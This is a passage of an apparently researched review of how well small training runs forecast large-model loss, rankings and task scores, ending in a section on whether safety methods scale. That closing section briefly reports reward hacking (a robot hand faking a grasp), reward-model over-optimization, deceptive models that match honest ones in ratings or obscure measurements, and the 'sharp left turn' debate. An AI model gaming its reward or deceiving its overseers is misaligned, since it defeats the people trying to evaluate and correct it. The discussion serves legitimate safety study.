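Small models needed this much searching because few of their configurations worked well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Luck in the search could therefore easily decide a comparison between two methods at the smaller size. If a team tries 16 random configurations for each method, and these shares apply to both, the chance that only one method gets a configuration this good is 39% at 4 million parameters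 but only 1% at 134 million.

Other choices affected how accurate the law was, but the law could be seen whichever was made. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%. The definition of a parameter had distorted earlier estimates of the best model size, but it made little difference to forecasts of the loss.

Lourie and colleagues then used these lessons to compare the two transformer designs described earlier, pre-norm and post-norm. The original transformer of 2017 was post-norm. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm, and an influential 2019 study still found post-norm better for translation between languages with plentiful data. To see whether small runs could have settled the question, Lourie and colleagues trained these numbers of configurations:

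| Model size | Pre-norm | Post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million parameters | 128 | 511 |
| 34 million parameters | 128 | 512 |
| 134 million parameters | 128 | 128 |

For each design, they fitted a scaling law to the two smaller model sizes and checked it at the largest. The whole experiment used about as much compute as a few training runs at a billion parameters. Pre-norm became easier to tune as the models grew, while many post-norm configurations still clustered around a worse loss.

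Post-norm eventually overtook pre-norm in the long-range forecast only when each design had its own floor. Fits with separate floors and with a shared floor predicted the results at 134 million parameters about equally well, so the check on larger models could not show which assumption was right. Lourie and colleagues point out that comparing distant forecasts amounts to comparing estimated floors, which are unreliable until the curves begin to flatten. They therefore advise against choosing a method only because it has the lowest distant forecast, and their own choice of pre-norm did not depend on that forecast. Their approach also requires both methods to use the same training data, because with different data a lower loss may not mean a more capable model.

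### A learning rate that did not carry over

A setting that works well in small models can fail in larger ones, making forecasts based on the small models wrong. Metz, in *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, shows this with a simple image classifier with three hidden layers. Metz chose a learning rate of 0.0003 using networks 64, 128 and 256 units wide, then used it for eight networks of different widths. Their losses fell almost exactly on a straight line against the logarithm of the width, over more than two orders of magnitude. But a network a little over ten times wider did far worse than the line predicted.

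Metz then trained networks of 12 widths at 12 learning rates, with three random seeds for each combination, or 432 runs in all. The best learning rate was lower for wider networks. With a lower rate, the largest network came close to the original forecast, so the forecast had been fairly accurate for a well-tuned network.

The same mistake can happen in the other direction, when settings chosen for a larger model are reused on smaller ones. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, fitted power laws to the results of small language models on a question-answering test. When they reused a larger model's settings, the smallest models fell furthest short of what they could have scored with better settings. This made the curve too steep, with an exponent of 0.30 instead of 0.22, and the forecasts for larger models too optimistic. If the best settings change with size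 differently for the team's two methods, fixed settings could create a crossover that proper tuning would remove, or hide a real one.

A large run that departs from the curve may therefore have a faulty setting. Ivgi and colleagues noticed that some of their pre-training runs had stopped at a higher loss than they expected from the other runs. When they trained these runs for longer, the losses fell to the predicted values. Metz warns that finding the fault can be extremely difficult in a very large model, because nobody can afford to repeat the run hundreds of times.

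### Making settings transfer

Hyperparameter transfer is meant to avoid the problem by building the network so that the same settings work at every size. The best-known method is maximal update parametrization (μP). *Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains the need for it with a very small network, in which weights U connect one input to n hidden units and weights V connect those units to one output.

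1. In the standard setup, each U starts at a size of about 1 and each V at about 1/√n, with random signs. The output is a sum of n products that mostly cancel, so it starts at about the same size for any n.
2. The first training step adds a small multiple of U to V. If that multiple is θ, the output now includes θ times the sum of the squares of U.
3. Squares can't cancel, so this sum is about n. A learning rate that moves the output by 1 in a network 256 units wide therefore moves it by 32 in one 8,192 units wide.
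4. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would prevent this, but some layers would then learn too slowly. Under μP, each layer has its own rule. The output weights start at a size of about 1/n and have a learning rate n times smaller, so the change in step 2 is about θ at any width. The input weights have a learning rate n times larger, because the smaller output weights weaken the signal that reaches them.

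In a standard image classifier, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192. A team can therefore tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. In one test, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with settings copied from a 40-million-parameter model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the pre-training. Nobody searched for settings at full size, so better ones may exist.

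The mathematical support is strongest for changes in width. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that in deep linear networks, the best learning rate approaches a fixed value above zero as the width grows. But *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that stable updates alone do not guarantee this convergence, especially when the number of training steps is much larger than the network's width. There is still no proof for general networks.

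Transfer to longer training is less reliable. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best learning rate did not carry over when a model trained for more steps with the same batch size (the amount of data per step). Transfer across width and depth also got worse at the smallest scales, where researchers would most like to tune.

Another option is to measure how the best learning rate changes with model size and amount of data, then extrapolate the trend. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* did this with models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. In the fitted formula, ten times as many parameters lower the best rate by 40%, and ten times as much data lowers it by 55%. The researchers used the formula to set the learning rate for models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, which they trained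 on 500 billion tokens. On two multiple-choice knowledge tests, both models did better than models with settings transferred by μP from a 2-billion-parameter model. All these models were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The researchers had combined several extensions of μP to cover such models, so the result may not apply to other versions of μP or other kinds of model.

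### How often rankings hold

Better tuning removes one cause of wrong rankings, but the performance curves of two well-tuned methods can still cross as scale increases. The most direct test is to train many candidates at several sizes and count how often their ranking changes.

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures by training more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the loss for four of them. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search for better designs. Lightweight convolutions combine each token with its neighbours instead of using attention, which a transformer uses to relate each token to the others. A mixture of softmaxes changes how the network computes its final probabilities.

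| Size (parameters of the standard transformer) | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolutions | Mixture of softmaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16 million) | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.37 |
| Small (60 million) | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Base (223 million) | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 1.70 |
| Large (738 million) | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 1.56 |
| XL (2.9 billion) | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | 1.45 |

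The Evolved Transformer had a slight lead over the standard transformer at the smallest size but lost that lead at the next size. Lightweight convolutions were 0.03 behind the standard transformer at the smallest size and 0.26 behind at the largest. The mixture of softmaxes stayed ahead at every size, but its largest version used about 1.8 times as much computation per pass through the network as the largest standard transformer.

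Adding two more designs, the Funnel Transformer and a transformer with gated linear units, gives 15 pairs to compare. In 11 of them, the design that was better at the smallest size was also better at the largest. The order reversed in three pairs, and the remaining pair tied. This count excludes the Switch Transformer because Tay and colleagues caution that they scaled its largest version badly. They trained every architecture with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, so some of the reversals may have occurred because those settings suited some architectures better than others.

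The better shape for a network can change with its size. Ivgi and colleagues trained transformers whose width was either 32 or 64 times their number of layers. The narrower shape did better in the smallest models, but the wider one improved slightly faster as models grew. The curves fitted to these results crossed, but their error bands overlapped at larger sizes, so the researchers could not say with confidence which shape would do better there.

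An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with ten alternatives. Developers had claimed that several of these reached the same loss up to twice as fast as AdamW. Many of the claims relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

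Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately. For several combinations of model size and amount of data, they changed one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They then fitted a formula to the best settings and used it to choose settings for models of 1.2 billion parameters. For AdamW, a full search at that size lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the formula's settings.

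After this tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest optimizers, such as Muon and Soap, treat each matrix of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from as much as 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with 20 tokens per parameter, but Wen and colleagues did not train models of that size. The developers of Kimi K2, a large language model, used a variant of Muon, but testing the prediction would require a matched run with AdamW.

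The order also changed with the amount of data. Muon was the best optimizer at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160. Some optimizers changed places during a single run as the learning rate fell, so a comparison partway through training could pick the wrong one. Semenov and colleagues got a different ranking in a similar study, which Wen and colleagues attribute largely to its smaller batches. A team should therefore run its tests with the batch size and ratio of data to parameters it plans to use, even if it has to test a smaller model.

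The largest of these tests concerned the choice of training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. They ranked the collections by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. The ranking at 150 million parameters matched the order at 1 billion for about 80% of the 300 pairs of collections, compared with 50% for guessing. Each small run took about 2% of the compute of a large one.

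Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws, and none gave more correct decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size. A ranking at one size can't be used to predict a crossover, so its success suggests that crossovers reversed relatively few pairs. The measured curves did cross often, but many of these crossings may have been noise, since the standard deviation of the largest models' accuracy across seeds could reach 2 percentage points. Scaling laws could in principle predict real crossovers, but fitting a slope adds error to the comparison.

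The learning rate, which strongly affected the rankings in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, may explain part of the remaining 20%. Magnusson and colleagues set it for each model size by a general rule and did not tune it for each collection.

### Better data and better models since 2019

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used small runs to compare the contributions of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public text collection. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on the same ten tests that Magnusson and colleagues used. At 10^19 operations, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

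Improvements from the data and from the recipe were mostly independent. A formula that added an effect for each explained 88% of the variation in scores. Within this range, a team could therefore choose its data and its model design in separate experiments. The factor of 3.7 leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers, because the oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer. It also leaves out what Patel and Han see as the main benefit of many model improvements, making very large training runs possible.

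They think careful data selection may matter less for larger models. Small models have little capacity and benefit from training on only the best text, whereas large ones can learn from much more text of mixed quality. Heavy filtering also leaves less text, so a large model may have to repeat it dozens of times, which can work worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. This problem would hardly appear in runs of 10^19 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a run uses about 6 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText, the 2019 collection. At the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the same ratio gives about 210 billion tokens, or 23 passes through OpenWebText.

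## Whether lower loss predicts performance on particular tasks

The people who use the team's model will care about tasks such as adding three-digit numbers or answering questions about law. Researchers call these downstream tasks because they test models on them after training. Few of the tokens that count towards a language model's loss have anything to do with such tasks, so a good forecast of the loss helps users only if the loss also predicts scores on the tasks.

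### From compute to loss to score

A common way to forecast a large model's test score has two steps. Researchers first fit a scaling law to small models and use it to forecast the large model's loss. They then fit a second curve relating the small models' test scores to their losses, and read off the score at the forecast loss. The second curve is often S-shaped, because scores start near chance and level off near a maximum.

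Each step adds its own error, and an accurate loss forecast can still give a poor forecast of the score. Suppose that, near the forecast loss, the score rises by 2 percentage points for every 0.01 drop in loss. A loss forecast that is off by 0.02, or about 1%, then shifts the forecast score by 4 points, even if the second curve, which converts loss to score, is perfect. If that curve is also off by 3 points, the total error is 7 points when the two errors are in the same direction and 1 point when they partly cancel. If the errors are independent and these are their typical sizes, the typical total is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points.

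The second curve also needs small models that do better than chance. If they all score about 25% on a test with four options per question, the team can't tell at what loss scores will start to rise. Even with better small models, a curve for raw models may not apply to the finished assistant. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can change task scores substantially without any change in pre-training compute.

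Loss closely tracks task scores in some settings but not in others. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) reports correlations between loss and score of −0.909 to −0.997 for six English tasks, and a simple exponential formula explained 84% to nearly 100% of the variation in scores. These figures describe models that the researchers had already trained, so they don't show how far the formula can be extrapolated. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) studied language models of up to 204 million parameters trained on chemical formulas. Loss fell steadily with more parameters and data, but on some tasks loss alone didn't predict the results.

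### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on such tasks stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply. They collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at 10^23. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, but those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

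The arithmetic results show that the model size at which an ability appears can vary for the same task. Wei and colleagues expect that better training data could also lower it.

One of their examples shows how a flat curve could lead researchers to give up on a method that would work with more compute. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3 but was trained with about eight times as much compute, scored above chance.

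### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the mark with probability p^10. The table assumes that each tenfold increase in compute halves the share of wrong tokens.

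| Training compute (operations) | Tokens right | Answers with all ten tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10^20 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10^21 | 80% | 11% |
| 10^22 | 90% | 35% |
| 10^23 | 95% | 60% |

The share of wrong tokens follows an exact power law, with no sudden change at any model size. Yet on a test of 100 questions, the model at 10^20 operations would score zero more than half the time, so the ability would seem to appear at 10^21. A team that measured the share of wrong tokens in the three smallest models would see it fall from 80% to 40% to 20%. The team could extend that trend to 5% at 10^23 operations and correctly forecast that the largest model would get 60% of the answers right.

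Schaeffer also produced an apparent jump in a vision model by applying all-or-nothing scoring, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Vision researchers usually score their models less harshly, and nobody had claimed that large vision models have emergent abilities.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. For six of their emergent tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it fell even among small models whose scores were near chance. But they called all-or-nothing scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label. They also said they could not predict from the steady fall in loss at what model size the scores would rise.

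The jump can also matter in practice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so someone who needs correct sums will find the model at 10^20 operations useless and the one at 10^23 fairly useful. Counting correct tokens makes the change easier to forecast, but users still experience it as sudden.

### Why multiple-choice scores are still hard to predict

On a multiple-choice test, the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. Usually, the option to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The model spreads its probability over all possible continuations of the text, so the options' probabilities needn't add up to 1. The table shows one question and three invented models.

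| Model | Probability of the correct option | Probability of the best wrong option | Loss on the correct option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.30 | Wrong |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.61 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.20 | Right |

The loss on the correct option keeps falling, but the large model would still answer wrongly if it gave one wrong option a probability of 0.32. Forecasting only the correct option's probability is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer and co-authors (2024) found that turning probabilities into accuracy takes several transformations, which weaken the statistical relationship between compute and the score.

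In 2024, Du and co-authors related task performance to loss instead of model size. Models with equal loss tended to do about equally well, whatever their size or amount of training data. Large models and small models trained for a long time therefore fall on a single curve, but it can still bend sharply. In their work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues cite this study as evidence that choosing a metric carefully can reduce irregular behaviour on downstream tasks but not eliminate it.

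### Trends that reverse

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling that McKenzie and co-authors documented in 2023. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that other researchers then found tasks on which scores fell at first but recovered in larger models, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling.

For example, a test might require a model to finish a famous saying with an unusual last word, and offer the usual ending as the alternative. A small model that hasn't learned the saying would pick at random and score 50%. A medium model that has learned the saying but often picks the usual ending despite the instruction might score 20%. A large model that follows the instruction might score 90%, but a straight line through the first two results would predict a score near zero for it.

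The first two measurements in this example are accurate, and more test questions or random seeds would only confirm the decline. The forecast fails because the large model solves the task differently from the medium one, and testing small models that don't yet use the second approach doesn't reveal that larger ones will.

### How often a simple curve fits

Inverse scaling and sudden jumps might be rare exceptions. To find out, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study by Gadre and co-authors, who had trained language models of various sizes on several public text collections and tested them on 46 tasks. For each task, they asked whether the score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as score = a × e^(c × loss) + b. It was for 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

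- **Inverse:** the score fell as the loss improved.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changed direction.
- **Noisy:** the score improved, but with large fluctuations.
- **Trendless:** the score had no clear relationship with the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score followed an S-shaped curve that is difficult to extrapolate.

Lourie, Hu and Cho give no numerical threshold for a close fit, so another researcher might sort the borderline tasks differently. The 39% figure also applies to only one formula and one set of models. A task in the breakthrough group might be predictable with an S-shaped formula once some models have passed the steep part of the curve, and a trendless task might show a trend over a wider range of losses. But the tasks included well-known tests that many teams use, so a team can't assume that a simple curve will fit its own tasks.

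They also found that small changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different held-out text, can change the trend. Models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two collections that consist largely of web text, followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, when the loss was measured on C4. When the loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to reach much better scores even at a worse loss. This is probably because RedPajama includes far more code, which helps a model predict code without making it better at HellaSwag. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same change of held-out text reversed which collection looked better.

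The other changes came from comparing Gadre and co-authors' results with those of Magnusson and colleagues, who used ten of the same tasks and some of the same training collections. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the older results but followed a clean trend in the newer ones, where each question had more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the newer results had no visible trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. The older models covered a wider range, and their trend was clearer. The groups also used different architectures and prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each change. It does show that a team can't assume a curve from a published study will hold for the same test in its own setup.

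### Methods that forecast task scores

One way to improve the two-step forecast is to use a loss closer to the task. Bhagia and co-authors do this with a model ladder, in which they train a series of small models, forecast the loss on the task itself, and convert that loss into accuracy. The forecast then doesn't depend on which general held-out text they choose. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* that the loss on a test's correct answers is hard to predict for the same reasons as the score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found more encouraging results with models that use the Mamba architecture. These models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, but their loss on the correct answers still followed a smooth curve. Converting that loss into accuracy still introduces error.

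Xu and colleagues blame much of the error on tests that mix easy and hard questions. If the loss on an answer is L, the model produces that answer with probability e^(−L). With a loss of 1.0 on every question, it gets 37% right. With a loss of 0.1 on half the questions and 1.9 on the other half, the average loss is still 1.0, but it gets 53% right. A single curve for the whole test ignores this difference, so they group the questions by difficulty:

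1. Train a series of small models and have each one attempt every question 100 times. Record how often it succeeds.
2. Group questions on which the success rate grows with model size in a similar way, and set aside those that fit no group.
3. For each group, fit the curve g + (1 − g) × e^(−aC^(−b) − c). C is compute, g is the score from guessing, c limits the highest score the model can reach, and a and b control how the score grows. Leave out groups whose scores barely improve or can't be extrapolated reliably.
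4. Combine the forecasts for the remaining groups. Then convert the result into a score for the whole test, using a smooth curve based on models that already exist.

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 on programming problems also divided the problems by difficulty. Xu and colleagues go further in their last step by estimating the score on the questions that the forecast leaves out. They trained eight models, the smallest with 122 million parameters, and forecast how a ninth, with 70 billion parameters, would score on eight tests. The table gives the forecast errors in percentage points.

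| Forecasting method | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss first, then score | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| One exponential curve from compute to score | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Broken power law | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Questions grouped by difficulty | 1.55 | 2.68 |

The average error of 1.55 points probably somewhat understates the error to expect on new models. Xu and colleagues compared five ways of grouping questions on the same 70-billion-parameter model, and the other four had average errors of about 2.5 to 3.4 points. The conversion in the last step can also use data from existing models as large as the target, such as Qwen2-72B. A laboratory training the largest model yet would have no existing model of that size to use. When Xu and colleagues applied the groups to a mixture-of-experts model, the average error rose to 3.11 points and the largest to 8.11. The average was still lower than with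 the two simpler methods they tried on that model.

Caballero and co-authors' broken power law joins several power laws smoothly, so it can follow a curve that bends. It had the largest single error in the table, on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The formula can describe a bend that the small models have already passed, but their results can't show where a bend will occur at larger sizes. Hu and colleagues also compared it with an S-shaped curve, and the broken power law had a lower average error on four of ten tests and a higher one on six, counting all of MMLU as one test.

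Hu and colleagues replaced the formulas with a neural network that learns from past training runs. They trained it on 144 runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, it takes the scores from the first 20% of training, along with the model's probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. The curves had the advantage of being given the true future loss, so their error came entirely from the second step, predicting scores from loss.

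About 90% of the improvement came from using a neural network on past scores, and 10% from the individual token probabilities. The network also gave each forecast a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and the ranges contained it 77.6% of the time. In a test by Hu and colleagues, the network correctly picked which of two runs would end with the better score in 76.6% of cases, against 63.7% for the S-shaped curves. It also worked on models about ten times larger than those it was trained on, and on one that was not a pure transformer.

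This is an easier problem than the one Xu and colleagues studied. The network needs the first fifth of the run it is predicting, and it extrapolates to five times that compute. It could help the team decide whether to stop a disappointing run early, but only after they complete that first fifth. On MMLU, its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curve and 3.9 for predicting the average score from the older runs.

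### Equal loss on the same data

A team choosing between two methods may be able to compare their losses without forecasting any scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different points in training) and found that changing the training data had a large effect on the relationship between training loss and loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the architecture or the way of splitting text into tokens usually had only a small effect, and changing the model's size, the length of text it can process or the optimization settings had almost none.

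The table compares Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which uses a running summary of the text instead of attention. Each model had about 420 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. The version of the Pile used here excludes copyrighted text.

| Training data | Model | Loss on held-out text from the same collection | Loss on ARC-Easy answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
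|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 5.27 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 5.73 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 6.07 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 5.96 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 6.34 | 2.94 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 6.25 | 2.95 | 5.33 |

On MMLU, switching Llama's training data from FineWeb-Edu to C4 raises the loss by 3.09, while switching from Mamba to Llama on FineWeb-Edu raises it by only 0.10. The gap between the two FineWeb-Edu models is larger on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, where they differ by 0.46. Training on the Pile gives the lowest loss on the Pile's own text but worse results than FineWeb-Edu on all three tests, so a lower loss does not show which dataset is better.

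Lourie and colleagues use this result in their method for small-scale experiments. If models trained on the same data have about the same capabilities at equal loss, then a method that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every capability with less compute. Suppose method B always needs half as much compute as method A to reach a given loss. B then needs half as much compute to reach an ability, whether that ability appears at a loss of 2.0 or 1.9. A team can therefore prefer B without knowing at what loss an ability will appear, or even which abilities to expect.

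One comparison of pre-norm and post-norm transformers checked whether lower loss predicts task performance by plotting accuracy against loss for several easy tests. Accuracy followed the same trend with loss in both designs. A team can run this check on its own methods with little compute, but only with tests on which small models already do better than chance, so it can't directly check abilities that appear only in larger models.

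Models with equal loss sometimes perform differently. Xu and colleagues found that at equal training loss, smaller models could score higher than larger ones on a Chinese-language exam. They think this is because the smaller models needed more training to reach that loss. On school mathematics problems, models trained with a constant learning rate did better at equal loss than those whose rate fell along a cosine curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found almost no effect from the learning-rate schedule, but they measured the loss on correct answers, and accuracy can change when that loss does not. They also mention a training method that adds layers gradually and changes how loss translates into accuracy.

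Models trained on the same data can still differ in particular skills when their losses differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes 64 training runs with transformers and other architectures, at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on the same high-quality data. Standard tests revealed several differences in skill between architectures that were barely visible in runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Experiments with models about 80 times smaller, on artificial tasks designed to isolate single skills, had predicted several of these differences. A team that cares about a particular skill could add such tasks to its small runs instead of relying on the loss alone.

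If the team's two methods use different data, Lourie and colleagues' argument does not apply, and the team would have to compare the methods' scores on the tasks themselves, as Magnusson and colleagues did.

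## Whether safety methods keep working on more capable models

The team also needs a method for making its model behave as intended. For example, the team could have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to give the kind they prefer. If that works on this year's model, the team will want to know whether it will also work on next year's more capable one.

Whether a safety method will keep working is harder to forecast than loss. The team can measure a large model's loss as soon as training ends, so a wrong forecast shows up at once. A safety method can fail while its score is still improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball instead of grasping it. A more capable model can also break an assumption the method relies on,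 such as that people can judge the model's output. People can compare two short summaries, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody could reliably judge whether a million lines of very complicated code are safe to run. Until the more capable model exists, the team can only test the method on weaker ones.

### Whether findings survive new abilities

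Jacob Steinhardt (2022) argued in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that increases in scale repeatedly produce new kinds of behaviour, so we should expect current trends to break. He gave four examples:

- Cheaper storage made it practical to learn from data. The idea of statistical translation dates from 1949, but IBM published its first such model in 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990.
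- Deep networks tend to lose to simpler algorithms when data and compute are scarce, but pull far ahead when both are plentiful.
- GPT-3 models could translate after seeing a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had trained them to do so. Their score on a standard translation measure rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters.
- Some networks trained on small mathematical datasets fitted their training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but failed on new ones. At around 100,000 steps their accuracy on new examples suddenly rose, and by a million it was nearly perfect.

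Steinhardt dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that trends will break more and more often. He admits that selection and a bias towards recent events probably affected the list. Four cases chosen in hindsight show that trends break, but are weak evidence that they are breaking more often.

In a later post in the same series, Steinhardt argued that many findings survive these changes. In 2013 researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that fool a network. Networks have changed a great deal since then, but he knew of none that was immune, and training on such inputs was the main partial remedy for all of them. Researchers also found from about 2016 that pre-training lets a model learn a new task from fewer examples, and the number needed kept falling until a handful was enough. He also gave an example from biology, the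 phage group, which studied viruses that infect bacteria. Many of its discoveries also held for complex organisms, though some biologists had doubted that anything so simple could be informative.

One objection is that these cases resemble each other more than future AI systems may resemble today's. All life shares an ancestry, and the networks in his examples all learn by gradient descent. One reader suggested that aliens who had studied only *E. coli* might expect humans to reproduce by dividing in two. Steinhardt replies that shared ancestry doesn't guarantee consistent findings, and that the reason a finding carries over often becomes obvious only afterwards. If so, a team can't easily tell in advance which of its own findings will carry over. Adversarial examples are also a weakness that persisted, and that isn't evidence that a remedy for some other weakness will keep working. Steinhardt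 makes an exception for a deceptive AI much smarter than people, which might deliberately obscure the results of measurements.

### Whether alignment carries over with capabilities

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicts a change that would defeat many safety methods at once. He expects AI systems at some point to start working very well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that let them reshape the world as humans can and chimpanzees can't. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and thinks that alignment (roughly, a system doing what its developers intend) won't carry over to those domains along with the capabilities. In a follow-up, he adds that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system already had. If he is right, a safety method could pass every test until shortly before it failed.

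Others have argued the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Steinhardt is hopeful because he thinks there are a fairly small number of natural ways for a network to generalize, and that doing what people actually want is one of them, so a little extra information could be enough to select it. He accepts that rating a model's outputs may not supply that information, since a deceptive model could get the same ratings as an honest one, but he hopes better tools for examining a network's internal workings will.

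The review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI acts on its own and how much people supervise it, and is mostly pessimistic. A commenter on the review is more optimistic, arguing that if capabilities grow smoothly, developers can learn from each generation of models and fix the gaps they find before the next, although AI that improves itself could upset this. Someone replied, in a self-described uncharitable reading, that this argument concludes there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one so far.

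The optimistic argument depends on corrections made for one generation of models still working on the next, which developers can check. But a good record would not settle the dispute, because Soares also expects methods to appear to work until the turn.

### Optimizing a learned reward too far

Some experiments deliberately vary capability using models that already exist. Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers can train an assistant to score highly with a reward model, or sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, pushing its score higher eventually makes the answers worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

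Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

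They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score R is

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
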